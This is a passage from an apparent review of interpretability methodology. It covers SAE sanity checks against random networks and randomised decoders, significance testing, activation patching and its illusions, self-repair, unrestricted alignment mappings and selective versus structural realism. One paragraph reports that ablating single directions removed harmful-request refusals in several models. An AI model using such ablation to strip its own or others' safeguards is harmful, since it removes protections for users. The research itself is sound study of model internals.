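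Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it generally stayed low. Some features in trained networks were also active on many different tokens and still scored well. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs have found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

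Researchers can therefore fix the test by comparing features with a similar spread, or by choosing a property that random networks lack. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that explanations of features from a random GPT-2 can score highly, but finds that the features don't recur when SAE training starts from a different random seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a method that reads features from a network's own dimensions without training a surrogate. It looked for 175 features in untrained versions of three models and found none in two and 11 in the third. Its average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones.

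If a score is much higher for the trained network than for random ones, the text, the architecture and the method aren't enough to explain the score. This doesn't show that the network uses the surrogate's features, because an SAE might wrongly describe the structure that training creates and still score better than it would on a random network. If the scores are similar, the features could still be right, since a random network also performs a computation that the SAE may describe correctly.

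### Surrogates that have learned less

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these controls test for different sources of apparent interpretability. Randomising the network shows how much of a score depends on what the network learned, and randomising part of the SAE shows how much depends on what the SAE learned.

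Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one control, they fixed the decoder at random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as real activations. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

The table gives average results over three runs for one type of SAE. Probing measures how well the single best feature distinguishes, for example, positive from negative reviews. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

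| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 on the automated test of explanations, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, so the usual scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

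An SAE whose decoder is fixed at random does not match a fully trained one. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, fixing the decoder at random removes most of the fully trained SAE's advantage over making no edit.

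The control with the best results is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times some perpendicular direction, which training can choose freely. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a real feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but a decoder can learn a great deal about a feature without pointing almost exactly at it. When they raised the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, but even that limit permits a similarity of about 0.31 to a real feature.

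The explanation scores are high for a similar reason. They depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the SAE with the nearly random decoder had an ordinary trained encoder. With the encoder fixed at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The probing results are harder to dismiss. An SAE with a random decoder scored only 0.03 lower, and even one with a random encoder scored well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Testing one feature at a time could be unfair if an SAE represents a concept with a group of features, but when they repeated the test with the best five, the fully trained SAE led the next best by only 3.0% to 7.9%. They also note that researchers label and edit features one at a time, which would make little sense if only groups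 had a meaning.

If an SAE clearly beats these controls, its score depends partly on what training put into the part they randomise, not only on the size of its dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues haven't run the controls on transcoders, but the same method should work there.

### Stating the questions first

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches, and searching 73,728 features for the best one has the same problem.

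*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this episode to argue that interpretability needs more careful statistics. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a network, and recommends that researchers state three things: which questions the surrogate should answer and how much weight each gets, what kinds of surrogate they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. If $q$ is a question, the score of a surrogate $e$ is its average error over the questions:

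$$L(e) = E_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{surrogate's answer to } q)\big].$$

A question can be about outputs or about interventions, such as what the network would do if we set a certain activation to 1.

The evidence for a mechanism depends on which predictions we test. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If we test only the output for each input, the circuit with just A, the circuit with just B and the circuit with both all predict correctly. If we also test what happens when we set each copy to 1 in turn, only the circuit with both predicts correctly, so the explanation becomes identifiable. Adding tests can never increase the number of simplified models that pass them all. But if we test only the output for each input, even careful statistics can't make the best-performing model evidence about mechanism.

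*Dead Salmons* also turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 2 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

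The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But none was significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, presumably because words like "terrible" are still recognisable after passing through random layers. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places did better on the last layers of Pythia-160m than on versions with random layers, although the model's input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude.

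*Dead Salmons* calls beating a fully random network a low bar. More demanding comparisons include randomising only one block of layers, which tests whether a result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained network, which tests whether the result depends on the later stages of training.

Claudia Shi and colleagues developed significance tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Three of the tests check whether a circuit is ideal, meaning that it does as well as the full network, that the rest of the network retains no information about the behaviour once the circuit is removed, and that no part of the circuit is superfluous. Two looser tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour better than random circuits from the same network, and whether removing it does more damage than removing them. Shi and colleagues tested six published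 circuits. The two that researchers had built into a network by hand met the ideal standards, while those discovered in trained networks met them to varying degrees.

A circuit that passes the looser tests is better than an arbitrary set of components, but other circuits may pass too. Two nearly disjoint circuits, like those that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, could both easily beat random circuits. The test of whether a circuit does as well as the full network starts from the assumption that it does, and the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. A poor circuit could pass if there are only a few prompts, so the test is severe only when it uses enough of them.

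### Cancellations that survive new tests

None of this gives much protection against compensating errors. Drude's prediction of the Lorenz number was use-novel, but it depended on two large errors. Testing it on more metals wouldn't have exposed them, because they offset each other in those metals too.

Suppose that a network reads complete computer programs and gives each one a score. One part of its surrogate wrongly adds 0.1 for every opening bracket, and another wrongly subtracts 0.1 for every closing bracket. Working programs have equal numbers of both, so the errors cancel in programs of any length, including those in languages the surrogate has never seen. A test like Friedman and colleagues' on JavaScript, PHP and Go would not detect these errors. A Java program with one missing bracket would reveal them, although it looks much more like the training data than programs in those three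 languages do. The surrogate would also outperform random networks or random circuits in any comparison on working programs, because its outputs there closely match the network's.

A new test exposes compensating errors only if it changes one error without changing the other by the same amount. Measuring the thermopower did this for Drude's theory. Comparing each part's output with the original's can do something similar for a surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer network had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. Training minimises this error, so a low value is accommodation and deserves little credit. But a high value in particular layers would be a warning that their errors may be cancelling, even if the final outputs matched perfectly on text not used in training.

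## What interventions add, and how they can mislead

Errors can cancel in a surrogate's ordinary predictions because the same inputs drive both errors. An intervention can change one without the other. In the earlier example, a network added contributions of 3 and 2 and its surrogate added 4 and 1, so both output 5. If we remove the first contribution from each model, the network outputs 2 and the surrogate outputs 1, which reveals the error in the second part. (The single-correction test puts an original part into the surrogate, whereas here we make the same change to both models.)

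Some changes don't expose the errors. If we add 1 to the first contribution in both models, both output 6 and the errors still cancel. We have to overwrite the contribution with the same value in both. The same is true of Drude's theory, where the errors cancel by multiplication rather than addition. Doubling the electrons' speed would quadruple the Lorenz number in both Drude's theory and Sommerfeld's, so the errors would still cancel. Setting the speed to the same value in both would expose the error in the heat capacity, as one of Pizzochero's hybrid theories did.

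### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, runs a network on a base input but replaces one internal activation with its value on a source input. We can try this on Lange and colleagues' toy network, which computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$). Suppose our explanation is that the neurons $e$ and $f$ together encode whether $a$ and $b$ differ.

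For the base input, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be true and $d$ false. Then $e = f = 0$ and $g = 1$, so the output neuron $i$ is 0. For the source input, let $a$, $c$ and $d$ be true and $b$ false, so $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. The output is again 0, this time because $c$ and $d$ are the same. Now we run the base input with the source's values of $e$ and $f$:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1) = 1.$$

According to the explanation, the network now has "yes, they differ" for both pairs, so it should answer "true", even though it answers "false" on each input alone.

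Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of base–source pairs with the predicted output}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}.$$

Our explanation is right about all 256 ordered pairs of the toy network's 16 inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the paper by Méloux's team on counting explanations, notes that larger networks usually have too many pairs to test, so researchers estimate the accuracy from a random sample.

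The one-step shortcut that matched this network's outputs perfectly gets every case wrong where swapping $e$ and $f$ should change the answer. It calculates $i$ directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so the swap never affects its answer. Its accuracy is still 75%, because the swap should change the answer for only 64 of the 256 pairs. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know what a model that ignored every swap would get.

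### Separating an edit from the damage around it

Researchers often want to edit a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than a neuron. They can encode the activation $h$ as coefficients $z$, change these to $z'$, and replace $h$ with the decoded result. Because the SAE reconstructs $h$ imperfectly, this replacement would disturb the network even if every coefficient stayed the same.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids the problem. Let $D$ be the matrix of feature directions and $b$ the decoder's constant offset. The reconstruction error is $e = h - (b + Dz)$. If we add it back after the edit, we get

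$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

Only the difference between the old and new coefficients affects the activation, and if we change nothing, $h' = h$.

For example, suppose the activation is (1.0, 0.6) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.5), with the 0.8 coming entirely from the feature we want to remove. Suppose later layers output twice the first number plus five times the second.

| Activation passed on | Value | Output |
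|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.0, 0.6) | 5.0 |
| Reconstruction, unedited | (0.8, 0.5) | 4.1 |
| Feature removed, error discarded | (0, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Feature removed, error kept | (0.2, 0.6) | 3.4 |

Discarding the error makes the feature seem responsible for a drop of 2.5. The feature actually causes 1.6 of that drop, and the reconstruction causes the other 0.9.

Keeping the error has a drawback. In the table, the first number is still 0.2 after the edit because the SAE missed that much of it. If the missed part belongs to the same concept, the network still has some of the information we meant to remove, so we may underestimate how much the concept matters.

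The edited activation may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls including edits of the same size in other directions, replacement values that occur naturally, and checks for effects the edit should not have. Even with good controls, we learn only what the edit does, and we need more evidence to explain how the network computes without it.

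### Perturbing the features in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to test their attribution graphs, which describe how features influence each other on a single prompt in the error-corrected replacement model. They changed some features' contributions inside the original network while keeping its attention patterns fixed, then checked whether other features and the output responded as the graphs predicted.

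For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a much smaller effect on the other path. We would expect this if the paths run in parallel.

The results for addition were less consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

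In a broader test on 20 prompts, they also ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on the features downstream. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly. So the graphs are good at predicting which effects will be large, but not exactly how large.

The hardest test was to make the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the original network, then compare all the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over later layers, their directions gradually diverged, and their sizes could become very different, especially with larger feature dictionaries. Comparing ordinary runs on the same prompts could not have revealed these differences, because the unperturbed models match exactly at every layer.

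Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if attention is fixed, their method almost guarantees that a direct connection between two features will pass an intervention test, because suppressing feature A subtracts its direction from the residual stream, which feature B reads through fixed weights. A more informative test checks whether the effect continues from B to a third feature, C, and on to the output.

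A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes this worse because its features write to several layers, so the result can depend on which layers we intervene on. If we suppress one of the shortcut's features in both layers of Lange and colleagues' toy network, we directly remove its contribution from the second layer's output. $i$ then drops to 0 as the shortcut predicts, even though the network computes $i$ differently. If we intervene only on the first layer, $i$ doesn't change, and the shortcut fails the test.

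Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, rather than zero, to change the output meaningfully. For example, suppressing a feature that promotes words with A as their second letter did little until they set it to −5 times its normal value. They openly report these choices and call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". A test is less severe if researchers can choose its strength and location after seeing the results, because a wrong graph then has more chances to pass.

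### A patch that opens its own route

Even an intervention that has exactly the predicted effect can give the wrong idea of how a network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction and leave the rest alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

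They illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected, so it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third seems to carry $x$ to the output.

Suppose we now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for the source input, as it would for any pair of inputs, even though the third unit stays at 1. The patch creates a new route to the output by moving information about the source input from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit.

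The same arithmetic can be described as a cancellation. Along the patched direction, the hidden activation contributes $+x$ to the output. Along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, it contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes another $+x$, so the total is $x - x + x$. The patch changes only the first term, so the first two no longer cancel. Interventions also expose compensating errors in a surrogate by breaking a cancellation, but here the cancellation is inside the network, and breaking it makes an idle component look important.

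Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect, to look for information about which name came first. They searched the MLP of layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (the difference between two logits) and how often the model then chose the wrong name.

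| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a considerable effect, while replacing the layer's entire activation had almost none. That would be very strange if the layer normally passed on the information about the names. In the residual stream, all three patches worked.

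Directions of the first kind are probably easy to find. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions simply reflect how networks represent information. The inputs determine which directions activations vary in, and there is no reason these should exclude directions that later layers ignore.

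Wu, Geiger and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch along only the first part, with the same inputs of 1 and 5, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch loses 80% of its effect. The test would therefore reject the one unit that everyone agrees carries the signal.

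This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 because they patch along the direction it spans. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss and returns the output to 5. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't work in the toy network. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of the supposedly illusory direction turns it into that same direction, and it passes the test too.

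Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network can't settle the matter, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

The two teams also disagree about whether the result in GPT-2 is large enough to matter. Wu, Geiger and colleagues treat it as a failure to find anything, since the MLP patch changed the answer only 4.2% of the time and accuracies of around 85% are common in their own work. They add that the reduction in preference can be misleading, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. That is true, but GPT-2 is usually much more confident on this task. Its average preference for the right name corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1,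 and a reduction of 46.7% would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. The patch has a real effect, even though it rarely changes the answer.

Both teams can be right because they are testing different claims. Changing this direction in the MLP pushes GPT-2 towards the wrong name, but patching the whole layer shows that GPT-2 doesn't normally send the information through this MLP. Anyone making a claim about the normal route needs to patch the whole layer too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues are also right that a direction should work on examples outside its training data. Makelov and colleagues tested the GPT-2 direction on new names and sentences, but in a separate experiment on factual recall they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which is much weaker evidence.

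### Parts that look idle because others take over

Interventions can also make a part that the network uses look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalls facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The ablation effect is how much that logit drops when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

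Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the output and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so we would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that it was smaller for most layers and prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual, and some late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain how the model learned to cope with missing parts.

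Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then

$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

The repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot, even for the same head. The rest of the network may restore almost none of the lost performance on one token but more than all of it on another, where the model then does better without the head.

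Some of this needs no later component to change its behaviour. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the scaling goes up by 2%. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the change is

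$$0.02 \times 10 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.31.$$

The rescaling made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect can occur even for a head in the last layer, which has no later heads to compensate for it.

A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a part. Comparing it with the part's direct effect helps, because a large gap between the two is a sign of repair. Holding the later components at their original values also helps, but it can hide some effects. For example, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention patterns in their tests, so they couldn't have seen any repair that works by changing where the model attends.

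Self-repair can also cause a surrogate that correctly describes the network's normal operation to predict the wrong response to an ablation, because the surrogate leaves out a backup that normally does nothing. This failure shows that the surrogate is incomplete, but its features may still be right.

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that normally receive signals from the region, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution to singing.

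### What happens if any mapping is allowed

To run an interchange intervention, we must first specify which activations correspond to which variable in the explanation. The simplest mapping assigns each variable its own neurons. Distributed alignment search, which is more flexible, rotates the activation space and assigns each variable some of the new axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes how this method trains the rotation to maximize interchange intervention accuracy.

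If we allow every possible mapping, the test becomes almost worthless. Consider a layer that only holds two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, in a network that later computes their XOR. Nothing has computed the XOR yet. But we can write a lookup table that gives each of the four activations two labels, its XOR and its value of $a$:

| Activation $(a, b)$ | "XOR" label | "$a$" label |
|---|---|---|
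| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If the base is (0, 0) and we swap in an XOR label of 1 from some source, the labels become 1 and 0. The table maps these labels to (0, 1), so we replace the activation with that. The rest of the network receives (0, 1) and outputs 1, as predicted. Every other swap also works, so the accuracy is 100%, but the table did the computation that we credited to the layer.

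Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild conditions, unrestricted mappings can perfectly align any network with any algorithm for the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each layer's activations could lead to any of the possible outputs, and that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm. The lookup table shows why the first and last matter. If two inputs with different XORs had the same activation, the table couldn't give them different labels. If the network answered wrongly on (0, 1), the swap would give the wrong output.

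The problem also arises in practice. Using randomly initialised language models, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of choosing between two names, which these models can't do.

We can respond by restricting the mappings. If we require each variable to lie along a single direction, the example above fails, because no direction gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) one value and (0, 1) and (1, 0) another. For weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the first pair requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and the second requires $w_1 = w_2$, so both weights must be zero, which gives all four inputs the same value. A later layer may have a suitable direction. In the four-neuron XOR network, for example, $h_3 + h_4$ is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The restricted test can therefore distinguish a layer that has computed XOR from one that only holds the inputs.

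But the restriction assumes something about how networks store information. If a network stored a variable in a curved or scattered way, a search for single directions would miss it. If we loosen the restriction, we need another way to tell how much of a match comes from the mapping rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity without further assumptions about how networks store information. Running the same search on random networks is a useful check, since a mapping that succeeds there is too powerful to be evidence of what training produced. Even a linear mapping can mislead, as the direction in GPT-2's MLP did.

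### How many interventions a claim needs

Even with a suitable intervention and mapping, we can't test every input, so we need to know how many trials are enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* answers this with a quantity called $D^*$. Some of the mechanisms that would make our claim false would behave very much like the network's real mechanism in our experiments. $D^*$ is the average evidence, measured by KL divergence, that each trial gives against the rival that is hardest to rule out, if we choose the best mix of the experiments available to us.

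If we want the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most $\alpha$, the average number of trials must be at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

For example, suppose that patching a set of attention heads gives the predicted answer 92% of the time, and we want to establish that the true rate is above 90%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%, and the KL divergence between the two is about 0.0024. With $\alpha = 0.05$, we need at least about 1,260 interventions. If the true rate were 94%, about 290 would be enough. Doubling the gap cuts the number of interventions needed by roughly a factor of four.

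If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough to tell the two networks apart. The paper constructs an example with two small networks, one in which four noisy units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes along a chain with no feedback. At a certain delay after the input, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability, so someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot learn which network it is. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

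Trained networks that behave identically can also differ internally. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to detect whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries this information, counting a set as carrying it if more than 90% of swaps succeeded. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

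Some of these differences may be small, because circuit size depends on a threshold. During one network's training, the score of the best three-unit set rose past 90%, so the circuit size dropped from four to three, though little else may have changed. The cost formula implies that claims about networks this close to the threshold are also the hardest to establish.

Surrogates can also be wrong about quantities that jump like this. The paper studies integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. Calculating it means cutting a system in two in every possible way, choosing one cut by one rule, and reporting a different property of that cut. A tiny change in the system can change which cut is chosen, making the reported value jump. The researchers fitted surrogates of the correct mathematical form to as many as 262,144 observed transitions of small networks. Near such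 a jump, surrogates that predicted transitions almost perfectly got the integrated information wrong by more than 20% in 1% of fits. Because this rate is low and the quantity is unusually sensitive, the result is a warning about thresholds and selection more than about surrogates in general.

The method also works on real language models. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers tested 223 claims that some set of attention heads, no larger than a given size, is enough for a task, and established 220 of them. They also found single directions whose removal cut the rates at which five models refused harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to 1.4% or less.

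The paper concludes that refusal in these models depends on one direction. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the limits of such evidence. Intervening on a model's activations can show that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

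More trials don't close this gap, because they only make us more certain of the effect we measured. With enough prompts, we could show beyond reasonable doubt that patching the direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP weakens the model's preference for the right name. But we would still have to patch the whole MLP to learn that the model doesn't normally get this information from it.

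## Which parts of a successful surrogate to believe

Most surrogates pass some of these tests and fail others. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for example, ranked the effects of ablations well but predicted their sizes less well. If partial success supports only partial truth, as Musgrave argues, we need a way to tell which parts of a surrogate to believe. Philosophers have proposed two ways to divide up a theory for this purpose.

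### The parts that do the work

Selective realism is the view that success supports belief only in those parts of a theory that produced the success. Stathis Psillos gave its most careful version in 1999. As Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, explains, Psillos counts an assumption H as essential to a prediction P if it meets three conditions:

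1. H, together with the theory's other assumptions and some background facts, implies P.
2. The other assumptions and background facts don't imply P without H.
3. No other available assumption could replace H. (A replacement has to fit with the rest of the theory, be able to explain something, and not have P written into it.)

An assumption is idle if a theory's success doesn't depend on it. Psillos uses the distinction between idle and essential assumptions to answer Laudan's list of successful false theories. For instance, Laplace believed in caloric, but Psillos argues that Laplace's derivation of the speed of sound doesn't depend on any particular view of what heat is. If so, the derivation's success was not evidence for caloric.

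Kyle Stanford objects that realists pick out the working parts in hindsight, from what later theories kept. That would make selective realism useless for deciding what to believe now. Lyons replies that Psillos's conditions don't refer to later theories, so a scientist could apply them as soon as the prediction succeeds. But Lyons finds that Psillos doesn't apply them in his own historical examples. For example, Psillos points out that physicists dropped the mechanical models of the aether and kept the general equations of motion, and he seems to infer from this that the models were idle. Lyons also thinks the third condition is too vague to use, partly because it leaves unclear when a rival counts as available.

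Scientists' own judgments are no better a guide to which parts of a successful theory to believe. Carnot believed that experiments had verified the false claim that heat is conserved. In 1910 the chemist Alexander Smith still described the atomic hypothesis as "a convenient form of speech".

In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers suggests a more usable procedure, which is to start from the successful prediction and work backwards through its derivation, keeping only as much of each assumption as the next step needs. It works especially well on Drude's theory. The Lorenz number depends only on the product of the electrons' mean squared speed and heat capacity, and Drude's value for the product was much closer to correct than his value for either quantity. Someone following the procedure in 1900 would have believed only the claim about the product, without needing Sommerfeld's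 theory to see why.

The procedure is harder to apply when it isn't clear what the parts are. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff predicted the pattern that light makes after passing through a hole in a screen by assuming that the light inside the hole behaves as if the screen weren't there. His predictions are extremely accurate, but modern calculations show that the assumption is badly wrong. A physicist later rewrote the assumption as a sum of many waves and found that some of them have no effect on the distant pattern. It isn't clear whether those waves count as an idle part of Kirchhoff's theory, because they come from the later rewriting.

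Vickers isn't convinced that they are parts of it at all. If a car weighs $K/3$, we can write its weight as

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{K}{2} - \frac{K}{4} + \frac{K}{8} - \frac{K}{16} + \dots,$$

but this doesn't mean that some parts of the car have negative weight. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also writes something as a sum, so we can ask the same question about its features.

### Keeping the relations and dropping the entities

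Structural realists believe the relations that a successful theory describes, but not what it says about the things that stand in those relations. John Worrall introduced the modern version in 1989, using the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's as his example. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic solid. No such solid exists, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory, where the vibrating quantities are electric and magnetic fields. Worrall describes this continuity as "one of form or structure, not of content", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*.

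A structural realist about a surrogate would believe that some variable in the network depends on two others in a certain way, but wouldn't insist that the variable is a particular feature with a particular meaning. The surrogate can still get the relations wrong. In Lange and colleagues' toy network, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had $i$ depend directly on the inputs, whereas the network computes it from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

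Relations can also be too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held an earlier form of structural realism. Saying only that some set of relations with a certain structure exists among things in the world tells us almost nothing, because we can always define such relations if there are enough things. Sutter and colleagues' result about unrestricted mappings shows much the same problem in a network, where the lookup table mapped a layer that held only the inputs onto the structure of XOR. Structural realists therefore need to restrict which relations count, just as researchers need to restrict their mappings.

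### Do networks escape the hindsight objection?

Researchers can find a surrogate's working parts without waiting for a better theory. They can delete a feature and see whether the surrogate's predictions get worse, which tests Psillos's first two conditions. They can also retrain the surrogate to look for rivals, which makes the third condition much less vague.

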